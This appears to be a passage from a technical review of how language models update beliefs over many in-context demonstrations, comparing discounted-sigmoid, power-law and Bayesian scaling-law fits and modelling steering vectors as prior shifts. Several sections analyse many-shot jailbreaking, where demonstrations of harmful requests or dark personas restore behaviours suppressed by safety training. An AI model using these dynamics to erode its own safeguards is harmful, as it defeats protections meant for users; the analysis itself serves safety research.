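If the demonstrations are independent given the concept, exact Bayesian updating doesn't discount later ones, so the 100th multiplies the odds by as much as the first. A positive α therefore needs an explanation. Bigelow and colleagues observe the power law but don't settle on a reason for it.

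The demonstrations may be redundant. If a prompt already contains several statements about manipulating friends, another one provides little new information, and a good Bayesian reasoner should discount it. But the simplest kind of redundancy gives the wrong curve, because the total evidence levels off. If every pair of examples has the same correlation ρ, then N examples are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a standard formula from survey statistics. With ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of examples is worth only 10 independent ones. Steady growth as a power of N would require a more specific pattern of overlap among the demonstrations.

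Studies of regression tasks show that the structure of a problem can produce power laws. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), the loss falls as a power of the context length when the importance of the problem's features declines in a regular way, and the exponent depends on how fast it declines. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) measures exponents of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for a sparse version and 0.43 for decision trees. If a fixed limit of the network caused the slowdown, the exponents would probably be more similar. The exponent for linear regression is also close to optimal, so a power law isn't in itself a sign of inefficient learning.

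The slowdown could also come from having more than two concepts, as in the earlier example with a close rival. If personas vary continuously in how often they give the matching answer, and all rates are equally probable at first, then after N matching answers the exact Bayesian probability that the next one matches is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the counting rule from the dice example, applied to two outcomes. The odds are N + 1, so the log-odds grow only as log(N + 1), and the loss falls roughly as 1/N. Exact updating therefore produces a power-law loss without any discount. I find this alternative the most interesting because α would then correct for the missing concepts, not for poor inference.

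Another reading is that the model tempers the likelihood, i.e., raises it to a power below one before using Bayes' rule. The power has to shrink as N^(−α), because a constant power would only reduce k and leave the growth linear. Every demonstration, including those the model has already read, then counts for less as the prompt gets longer. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) instead proposes tempering the old posterior before each update, which makes earlier evidence fade. If a fraction δ of the old log-odds survives each step, the evidence levels off at k/(1 − δ). This version also predicts that recent demonstrations count for more, which an experimenter could test by reordering the demonstrations in a prompt with mixed labels.

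These assumptions give different curves:

| Assumption | Increase in log-odds after N matching demonstrations | At large N |
|---|---|---|
| Independent demonstrations, exact updating | kN | Grows in proportion to N |
| Likelihood raised to a fixed power t | tkN | Grows in proportion to N |
| Equal correlation ρ between demonstrations | kN/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) | Levels off at k/ρ |
| Old evidence fades by a factor δ | k(1 − δ^N)/(1 − δ) | Levels off at k/(1 − δ) |
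| Continuous range of personas, all rates equally probable | log(N + 1) | Grows as log N |
| Belief-dynamics model | γN^(1−α) | Grows as a power of N |

The fading row leaves out the effect on the prior, which would also fade. With constants fitted to the data, several of these curves could look alike between 0 and 128 demonstrations. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which concerns people's beliefs in interactions with AI, uses separate candidate models for underweighting, fading, and an effective sample size that grows as a power of the number of trials. Doing the same for language models would be a sensible precaution.

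Limited computation is another possible explanation, since a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to extract and combine everything in a long prompt. The evidence is mixed. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models sequences of biased coin flips and found that they broadly followed Bayesian updating, with errors mainly due to miscalibrated priors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that in two harder environments, no model updated accurately without a reasoning step. As experiments accumulated, the average probability that the models assigned to the true hypothesis fell more than 30 percentage points below that of a reference procedure.

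How much a demonstration shifts a model's beliefs evidently depends on the model as well as the text. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far 16 pieces of evidence moved each model toward the truth. The average shift multiplied the odds by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. A larger shift isn't necessarily better, since a model can overreact.

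Finally, some of the slowdown may come from averaging. Bigelow and colleagues sampled 100 prompts for each number of demonstrations and fitted their formula to the averages. If each prompt caused an abrupt switch, but at a different number of demonstrations, the average would still rise gradually. The fitted α would then partly describe differences between prompts. To check this, one would have to follow individual prompts as demonstrations are added.

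### The resource-rational argument

Wurgaft and colleagues make the most developed case for the discount. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to a task given the learner's limits. They assume neural networks have two limits: they are biased toward simple solutions, and they use data less efficiently as training goes on. In their work, N counts training steps, not demonstrations.

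Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on sets of between 4 and 4,096 tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own mixture of colored balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The other settings are linear regression and labeling noisy items. The researchers compared the networks with the same two kinds of exact Bayesian prediction as in the dice example. The memorizing predictor, as they call it, considers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor considers every possible task. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one.

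To explain the change, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual update between the two predictors:

log posterior odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔK is a penalty for that predictor's greater complexity. The researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the compressed size to a fitted power β. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence from the data, so the simpler predictor is favored. The evidence eventually outweighs the penalty.

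The formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions with only α, β and γ fitted to each set of 11 training runs. Across 72 sets, the average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. Without α, the predicted switch to memorization came much too early. To get a good fit in three of the classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's compressed code size by five, because their complexity estimate had failed to capture the networks' tendency to memorize when there were few tasks.

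The formula also predicts that the time to memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. To test this beyond the usual 100,000 steps, the researchers trained one network on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and another on 512 tasks for 10 million. The prediction held well overall, except at the last two points.

These experiments are good evidence that networks accumulate evidence sublinearly during training, but weaker evidence that doing so is rational. Wurgaft and colleagues take the power law from observed training curves rather than deriving α from a network's size or computing budget, and any slow learner is optimal if its slowness counts as one of the constraints. They conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given their assumptions.

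The discount seen in training may not carry over to prompts. During training, each batch changes the weights a little, and gradient descent unsurprisingly wastes some of the information. In a prompt, the weights don't change, and attention can reach all the demonstrations at once. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their results might extend to prompts because some researchers view in-context learning as a kind of optimization, but they propose this as further work. Evidence for the discount in prompts therefore has to come from prompt experiments.

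### The loss that the formula implies

The derivation itself also has a problem, because Bigelow and colleagues obtain the evidence by adding up losses, which are a different quantity. The evidence in a demonstration depends on how well c and c′ predict its label, while the model's loss also depends on its existing belief in c. As that belief approaches one, the loss on labels that match c approaches zero, even if every demonstration is still equally strong evidence.

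One can check the result by calculating the loss from the finished formula. If z is the log-odds after N demonstrations, the loss on the next matching label is −log σ(z), or log(1 + e^(−z)). When z is large, this is close to e^(−z), so

implied loss ≈ e^(−b)·exp(−γN^(1−α))

The derivation assumed a loss that falls as a power of N, but it implies one that falls almost exponentially in N^(1−α). The table below compares the two for the worked curve, where A = γ(1 − α) = 0.5. The last column gives the local exponent, which is roughly the percentage by which the implied loss falls when N rises by 1%. Under the assumed power law, this exponent would be 0.5 in every row.

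| N | Assumed excess loss, 0.5/√N | Implied loss | Local exponent of implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.05 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 0.083 | 0.127 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 4.0 |
| 144 | 0.042 | 0.0003 | 6.0 |

From N = 64 to N = 144, the implied loss drops about fifty-fold, while the assumed loss drops by a third. The assumed loss is also far too low at the start for a model that gives the matching answer only 2% of the time.

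Applying the power law only to the middle of the curve does not rescue the derivation, because the implied loss has no middle stretch with a single exponent. Its local exponent passes 0.5 at about the fifth demonstration and keeps rising. For power laws in training, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) does describe such a stretch, between a plateau at small amounts of data and a floor at large ones, and the single exponent holds only there.

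The log-odds would be consistent with a power-law loss if they grew as b + g·log N, where g is a constant. The odds would then be proportional to N^g, and the loss would fall as N^(−g) once belief is high. The belief-dynamics model comes close to this when α is near 1, because γN^(1−α) is then almost a straight line in log N. The inconsistency is therefore mild when α is large and becomes severe as α gets smaller. Because log N is undefined at N = 0, the logarithmic version needs an adjustment there, whereas the formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives the prior.

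None of this matters much for predicting when a model's behavior changes. Between beliefs of roughly 10% and 90%, which the worked curve crosses between about 4 and 40 demonstrations, the fitted constants determine the shape, and the formula can describe the data well whatever its origin. The formula and the assumed power law, which has no floor, differ in the tail. After 144 demonstrations, the probability of an answer that breaks character is about 3 in 10,000 under the formula and about 4 in 100 under the power law. On an ordinary graph of probability, both curves are nearly flat and close to the top, but their estimates of how often a model will still refuse after a long jailbreak prompt differ by a factor of about 120.

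## How well many-shot learning curves fit

A many-shot learning curve plots the probability of the demonstrated answer against the number of demonstrations, N. Researchers have proposed several formulas for these curves, including the discounted sigmoid. The formulas differ in where the curve starts, how it rises and where it levels off.

### Three formulas

The simplest is the power law for the loss that Bigelow and colleagues assumed in deriving their discount, written here with s as the exponent:

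loss(N) = L(∞) + A/N^s

The formula has three free parameters, L(∞), A and s. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that a law of this kind describes how behaviors suppressed by safety training return as demonstrations accumulate. The formula has no term for a prior, and at N = 0 its loss is infinite, so the predicted probability is zero. Anil and colleagues also proposed a bounded version that replaces N with 1 + N/n_c, which makes the loss at N = 0 finite but adds a fourth parameter, n_c.

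Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start instead from the mixture formula, with M tasks as the concepts and a prior probability ρ for each. To get a closed formula, they assume that all the examples in the prompt are identical. The product of the probabilities that a task gives to them then becomes a power, and

p(next example) = Σ P_m^(N+1)·ρ_m / Σ P_m^N·ρ_m, summed over the tasks m

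where P_m is the probability that task m gives to the repeated example. Real demonstrations differ from one another, so the formula can only describe average behavior.

With M tasks, each rating the examples of all the others, the law has M² probabilities and M priors to fit. A learning curve shows only M of those probabilities directly, namely how probable each task makes its own examples, because that is where its curve levels off. Arora and colleagues therefore let each task give a single probability to all foreign examples. They also multiply N by an efficiency coefficient K, because an example consists of several tokens and some examples are more informative than others. This leaves 3M + 1 parameters. For a single behavior the law is

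p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(KN+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(KN+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(KN) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(KN)]

P⁺ is the probability of the demonstrated answer under the right task, and P⁻ its probability under the alternatives. Some rearranging puts the law in a more familiar form:

p = P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻)·σ(b + KN·log(P⁺/P⁻)), where b = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻)

This is a logistic curve in N with a floor P⁻ and a ceiling P⁺, the two answer probabilities that Bigelow and colleagues fix at 0 and 1. Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, without any discount, and a K below 1 effectively raises the likelihood to a fixed power.

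| | Power law | Bayesian scaling law | Discounted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters for one curve | A, s, L(∞) | P⁺, P⁻, K, prior odds | b, γ, α |
| At N = 0 | Probability zero | Average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the priors | σ(b) |
| In the middle | Excess loss falls by about s% when N rises by 1% | Log-odds of the task rise in proportion to N | Log-odds rise as N^(1−α) |
| Plateau | e^(−L(∞)), approached slowly | P⁺, approached exponentially | Always 1 |

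### Fits to small networks

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on data with known sources, using the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. Each document came from one of five hidden Markov models, chosen with equal probability. They trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on these documents, ranging from 1 to 16 layers (about 8 to 114 million parameters), with about the same total computation for each. Each test prompt was a series of short sequences from one of the five sources, and the researchers recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct last token of each sequence. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the prompt.

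Besides the power law and its bounded version, Arora and colleagues tried a logistic function of log N, again for the loss. It is almost the same formula as the bounded power law, apart from the position of a 1 in the denominator. They measured the error as the root-mean-square error in probability, divided by the average probability. To test extrapolation, they fitted each law to the beginning of the curve and measured its error on the rest. Averaged over the five network sizes that could learn in context, the errors are:

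| Law | Fitted to whole curve | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Logistic in log N | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The laws fit whole curves almost equally well. The Bayesian law is clearly better only at predicting the remaining 95% of a curve from the first 5%, and the plain power law is slightly better when fitted to the first 10%.

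Even the Bayesian law's advantage at 5% depends on how Arora and colleagues reduced the number of parameters. When they left all the probabilities free, the law had an error of 0.182, the worst of any formula they tried. When they shared parameters by the source of the examples instead of by the task used to score them, the error was 0.060, about the same as for the power law. The good extrapolation therefore depends at least as much on a well-chosen restriction as on Bayes' rule.

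The fitted parameters are better evidence because they can be checked against the dataset. The priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five sources, as they should be, and K was larger when the examples were longer and so carried more information. A power law can't be checked this way because its parameters, A and s, don't correspond to anything in the dataset.

K may not be constant. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained GPT-2-type networks on synthetic regression problems for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal predictor, and compared how many demonstrations the networks and the optimal predictor needed to reach a given error. The networks needed about as many as the optimal predictor for modest targets, but often 1.5 times as many for demanding ones. If each demonstration were worth a fixed fraction of an ideal update, that ratio should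 stay the same, so the result favors some kind of discount. However, Joo and Klabjan trained with at most 50 demonstrations and tested with up to 100, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar length.

### Fits to instruction-tuned models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The datasets were a test of commonsense statements, a logical reasoning test, a set of harmful requests, and the Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy questions that Bigelow and colleagues also use. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window. They discarded the last tenth of each window because many models deteriorated there.

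The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Errors varied widely across models and datasets. On the persona questions, the Bayesian law's errors ranged from under 1% of the average probability, for the largest Llama, to about 11%, for a small Gemma. On the harmful requests, none of the laws fit the original Gemma 2B, with errors larger than the average probability.

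The Bayesian law ranks second only because of one combination, Gemma 7B on the harmful requests. Without it, the Bayesian law and the plain power law both have an average error of about 0.156, and the other two laws average 0.153. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a persona, the Bayesian law has the lowest error only once, for Machiavellianism in the largest Llama model. The plain power law does worst in nine of the twelve combinations with a Llama model, perhaps because it has to start from zero.

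Arora and colleagues write that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning but do not prove it, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well.

### Does fine-tuning change only the prior?

The parameters of the Bayesian law are interpretable, so unlike those of a power law, they can help distinguish two possible effects of training a model not to show a behavior. The training may lower the behavior's prior, or it may damage the model's ability to produce the behavior at all. If only the prior changes, b falls while K and P⁺ stay the same, and enough demonstrations fully restore the behavior.

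In the synthetic setting, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on data from one of the five sources, the favored source, and fitted the law again. After enough training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favored source. Larger networks needed more training before this happened, but the probabilities that the networks assigned to the other sources' own examples changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one output to another, lowered the per-example probabilities for all the sources, including the favored one. All the laws fitted worse as either kind of training went on, so the fitted parameters are least reliable where they changed most.

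For real models, the evidence is a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The fitted priors for the harmful requests and the three personas were lower in the tuned model, and its belief in them still approached certainty as demonstrations accumulated. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning merely modifies the prior and leaves knowledge of the task alone. Their other fitted parameters don't bear this out:

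| Dataset | K, base | K, tuned | P⁺, base | P⁺, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense statements | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

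(The persona rows give a range because the researchers fitted the trait and its opposite together.)

Tuning changed the ceiling P⁺, which is the probability of the answer when belief is certain, on both the persona questions and the harmful requests. On the persona questions, the share of matching answers levels off at 53% to 63% for the base model but reaches almost 100% for the tuned model. Tuning made the model much better at adopting a demonstrated persona, whichever persona the examples showed. On the harmful requests, the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39, so the answer stays less likely than before tuning even when belief approaches certainty. This drop may overstate the loss of ability, because Arora and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and a model that complied in other words would score low.

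Each demonstration adds K·log(P⁺/P⁻) to the log-odds, so the speed of learning depends on P⁺/P⁻ as well as K. The lower values of K in the persona rows therefore don't necessarily mean slower learning. For Yes-or-No questions, it is reasonable to assume that P⁻ is one minus the probability that the opposite persona gives its own answer. For narcissism, the gain per demonstration is then 0.03 to 0.04 in the base model and 0.10 to 0.14 in the tuned one. The tuned model learns more than three times as fast, although its K is only a quarter as large.

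The comparison thus supports the weaker claim that instruction tuning lowered the model's prior on the three personas without removing its ability to adopt them. It does not show that only the prior changed, and for harmful requests the fitted ceiling suggests that something else changed too. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the base model deteriorated in long contexts.

### Which data could tell the formulas apart

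Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their formula and the model's behavior on held-out data, in experiments that also varied the steering. They do not compare the formula with the Bayesian scaling law or the power law on the same curves. A high correlation on its own says little about which one is right, as a small calculation shows. Take the earlier worked example of a discounted sigmoid, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Then choose the parameters of the other laws so that they have the same plateau and pass through the same points at 16 and 36 demonstrations:

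| N | Power law | Discounted sigmoid | Bayesian scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.000003 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 0.991 | 0.9993 | 0.99999 |

At four demonstrations, the power law predicts that the behavior almost never occurs, while the discounted sigmoid predicts that it occurs one time in eight. Yet their predictions correlate at 0.99 across the 25 values of N that Bigelow and colleagues tested, from 0 to 128. Almost any two curves that start low and finish high will correlate strongly, and points on a plateau raise the correlation without testing the shape of the rise.

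The same problem appears in research on AI agents. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tracked how agents improved over at least 12 hours of work on each of 134 tasks, and compared several S-shaped formulas for the average score. Time takes the place of N, and the log-Gompertz formula is algebraically the same as the probability implied by a power-law loss. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical errors were 0.390 for a logistic function of log time, 0.398 for a probit, 0.402 for the log-Gompertz and 0.404 for a Weibull curve, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in log time. The data therefore rule out a straight line but hardly distinguish one S-shape from another. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the logistic was chosen for theoretical reasons, not for its fit.

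The most useful measurements for comparing the formulas lie between N = 1 and the threshold, where the formulas differ by ten percentage points or more. There are many such points when a model needs dozens of demonstrations to learn a behavior, but almost none when it needs only three or four. Llama-3.1-70B is therefore a poor test of the formula despite its high correlation, because Bigelow and colleagues found that it matches a persona after a few examples. Their task with permuted sentiment labels is a better test because the model needs substantially more demonstrations to learn it.

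The curves also differ in how high they are at their steepest point. On a plot against log N, a power-law loss gives a curve that is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, and a logistic function of log N is steepest at 50%. The discounted sigmoid and the Bayesian law are steepest about 61% of the way up if b = −4, whatever the values of α and K.

The formulas' predictions also diverge in the tail, where the discounted sigmoid and a power law were already far apart. After 128 demonstrations, the three columns above imply that the model answers out of character about 9 times in 1,000, 7 times in 10,000 and once or twice in 100,000. A ceiling on the log-odds makes the formulas harder to compare, though. If even the right persona answers 1% of the questions wrong, the log-odds flatten at about 4.6, which is easy to mistake for a discount on the evidence.

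Averaging hides these differences. The single-task curves in *EdgeBench* include long plateaus, sudden jumps and reversals, and only their average is smooth. According to its appendix, an average of sigmoids with different midpoints or slopes is still S-shaped but generally not a sigmoid, so the fitted slope partly describes the mix of tasks. An average can also hide opposite trends. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measured how well models rank texts by difficulty. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.603 without examples to 0.646 with one example per class, then stayed almost flat. But the correlation fell at every step, from 0.797 to 0.751, on the collection with the longest documents and rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642, on the one with the shortest.

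### Curves that fall

None of the formulas can produce a falling curve. In the Bayesian scaling law, every demonstration shifts weight toward the tasks that make the demonstrated answer more probable, so that answer's probability can only rise or stay the same. But many studies from 2025 and 2026 report falling curves. Most of these studies measure task accuracy rather than persona adoption, and the pattern depends on both the task and the model.

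More demonstrations usually still help on classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four collections of classification tasks, with up to 128 demonstrations. It also tested mathematics and detective stories, using demonstrations that included their reasoning. On these tasks, the accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models was unstable and often fell as demonstrations were added, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Models trained to reason before answering improved almost steadily. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66% with 16 demonstrations to 73% with 128, but with its reasoning switched off it scored only 66% with 128.

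Accuracy also depended on the order of the demonstrations. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same demonstrations five times, the spread in accuracy on reasoning tasks grew with the number of demonstrations. All the formulas above depend only on that number, so this variation counts as noise.

Exceptions also occur on simpler tasks. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was far ahead of the other models with 4 demonstrations but behind all of them with 128. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model tested improved, peaked and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples.

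Proprietary models can also stop improving or get worse as demonstrations are added. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that hundreds of demonstrations gave lower scores than a few on academic benchmarks, partly because the models made more mistakes in the output format. The proposed reason for the lack of gain is that a strong model such as GPT-4.1 already has the knowledge and needs only a few examples to bring it out. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about 1.8% in accuracy between 8 and 512 demonstrations, with a decline over the last part of that range, while GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. A model with extra pretraining for many-shot learning gained over 15% and kept improving up to 1,024 demonstrations, which suggests that the flat curves come from the models' training rather than a lack of information in the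 prompt.

The largest drops in accuracy are in models that take images as well as text. Rostami (*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, 2026) gave such models correctly labeled pictures as demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at sorting pictures into four categories fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 38% with 64. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The models still produced valid labels, so formatting wasn't the cause. Rostami also reports a decline in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but from a single run with at most eight demonstrations and 40 test pictures.

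A belief-update account could explain a fall in accuracy if the demonstrations were evidence for a wrong concept, such as "repeat the last label". Rostami tracks how often a model's answer equals the label of the latest demonstration, and proposes to stop adding demonstrations once that rate climbs. But the collapse seems to have a more mechanical cause. With 16 demonstrations, a small trained add-on in the part of the network that connects images to text, and in the network's early and middle layers, raised accuracy on an invented labeling rule from 39% to 91%, while an add-on of the same size in the late layers did not. Text-only prompts do not pass through the image-to-text connection, so the result may have little bearing on persona experiments.

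The good fits to persona data come from a favorable selection of curves. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviors that they expected to approach 100% within 128 demonstrations, and Arora and colleagues excluded the end of the context window, where performance deteriorated. Both choices are sensible for studying how evidence accumulates, but they limit the formulas to curves already known to rise. A forecast for a new task or a much longer prompt would also need a term for what happens when the context gets too long. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes such a term. Its formula relates performance to training compute and context length, and the benefit of added context ends at the model's context limit.

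As in the regression studies, the shape of a rising curve may depend more on the problem than on the model. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the same learner improves exponentially in a uniform environment but as a power law when it keeps meeting rare new situations. On this view, a fitted α for persona questions partly measures how varied the questions are. One could test this by comparing the exponents for the same model on two prompts of equal length, one with near-duplicate statements and one with statements chosen to differ as much as possible.

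## Steering vectors as a change of prior

In the formula for demonstrations, the log prior odds b stay fixed while evidence accumulates. Bigelow and colleagues argue that a steering vector changes the prior term by an amount proportional to the steering magnitude m and independent of the prompt. The derivation takes only a few lines of algebra, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

### From a linear readout to a sigmoid

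Suppose that a logistic classifier can read the belief in a concept c from the hidden state v. Like the linear probe described earlier, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in v. Adding a constant u gives the log-odds:

log-odds of c = w·v + u

Here w is the list of weights, and w·v is the weighted sum. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, so

steered log-odds = w·(v + m·d) + u = (w·v + u) + m·(w·d)

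The part in brackets is the unsteered log-odds. The added part doesn't contain v at all, so it is the same for every input. Writing a for w·d gives

belief = σ(unsteered log-odds + a·m)

For a fixed prompt, the belief is a logistic function of m. With the three-number steering vector from the earlier example, (1.5, 0, −0.5), and weights of (1, 2, −1), a is 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2. A belief that starts at log-odds of −4, or about 2%, rises to 12% at m = 1, 50% at m = 2 and 88% at m = 3.

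Bigelow and colleagues derive this result in more steps. They write the hidden state as a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and assume that the classifier's weights point along d, which makes a equal to the squared length of d. Their appendix defines a as half the squared length but substitutes the full squared length a few lines later, and the signs in front of w·v change between steps. They also use b for both the classifier's constant and the log prior odds. These inconsistencies don't affect their results, because they estimate a and b from the model's behavior. The constant shift requires only a linear readout, not perpendicular directions, although a vector that overlaps with other concepts will shift those too.

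A more serious assumption is that the network uses something like this classifier. Researchers can often train a classifier to detect a concept that the later layers don't use. In that case, adding the corresponding direction would not change the answers, so evidence for the assumption has to come from steering experiments.

Equal changes in log-odds can be very unequal changes in probability, so experimenters need to use log-odds to compare a steering vector's effect across prompts.

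### Prior or evidence?

After steering, the log-odds are the sum of the log prior odds, the log Bayes factor of the text, and a·m. Bigelow and colleagues group a·m with the prior, which multiplies the prior odds by e^(a·m), because the shift doesn't depend on what the text says. For example, a vector for happiness should make a model's answers happier even when the prompt is gloomy.

We could equally count a·m as evidence. The vector would then act like an extra observation that is e^(a·m) times as probable under the concept as under its alternative, which is evidence against the concept if m is negative. This reading has some appeal because a difference-in-means vector is built from the average effect of texts on the hidden state. Bayes' rule adds the logarithms of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, so we can't distinguish a shifted prior from one fixed piece of separate evidence by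 measuring the model's answers. It is reasonable to call a·m a change of prior because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but we learn nothing more about the network by calling it that.

Two other possibilities do make different predictions. Steering might work like additional demonstrations, so that each actual demonstration would add less evidence, as later demonstrations already do. Or it might change how heavily the model weighs the demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows each possibility for the earlier worked curve, in which the log-odds are −4 + √N. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

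| What steering changes | Steered log-odds | Gap at N = 0 | Gap at N = 16 | Gap at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, or a fixed piece of separate evidence | −4 + 2 + √N | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The number of demonstrations, by 4 | −4 + √(N + 4) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The weight of the demonstrations, by half | −4 + 1.5·√N | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the difference between the steered and unsteered log-odds stays constant as the number of demonstrations N grows, that favors a shifted prior. If the difference is zero without demonstrations and increases with N, steering has changed how the model weighs evidence. Experiments need to vary both N and the steering magnitude m, because a sigmoid in m at a single prompt length is consistent with both explanations. An evidence weight that changes in proportion to m also makes the log-odds linear in m.

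Another test would use demonstrations of the opposite persona. A shifted prior should still raise the log-odds of the target persona, whereas giving the demonstrations more weight should lower those log-odds. An experimenter could also add the vector only at the final question, which leaves the hidden states of the demonstrations unchanged.

### Token probabilities in a simplified model

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived a similar curve without assuming a classifier. They studied a simplified language model that stores one adjustable vector for each context and converts it into logits with a single matrix. Concepts are separate groups of tokens. In their illustration, a vocabulary of nine letters has lowercase, uppercase and Greek groups, and every token is more probable after a context from its own group than after one from another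 group. They assumed that the trained model reproduces these probabilities exactly, and they steered it with a difference-in-means vector.

Since the logits are linear in the hidden state, adding the difference between two average hidden states adds the difference between two average sets of logits. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns the addition into multiplication:

steered probability of a token ∝ p(token)·e^(m·M)

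M is the token's average log-probability after the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the token's log-odds, although it compares one token's probability in two sets of contexts and isn't the log-odds of a concept in the sense used so far. Tokens that belong to the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or less.

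Take a model steered toward impoliteness, and suppose that "rude" has an M of 1, "insulting" an M of 2 and every other word an M of 0:

| m | "rude" | "insulting" | Other words | Both target words | Log-odds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | −2.9 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 83.9% | 16.1% | −1.6 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 53.0% | 47.0% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 13.9% | 69.7% | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.6 |
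| 4 | 6.6% | 90.5% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 3.5 |

The probability of "rude" rises while it is mainly gaining probability from other words, then falls once it starts losing probability to "insulting". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The total probability of the target concept always rises with m, along an S-shaped curve. The probability of a single token rises, peaks and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it.

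However, the theorem does not show that the target's probability is a logistic function of m, because it gives a sigmoid only after a change of scale on the horizontal axis. In the table, the log-odds rise by 1.3 in the first step and by 1.9 in the last, because "insulting", which responds more strongly, makes up a growing share of the target. They would rise linearly with m if both target words had the same M. The theory therefore gives more support to the S-shape than to the exact logistic formula.

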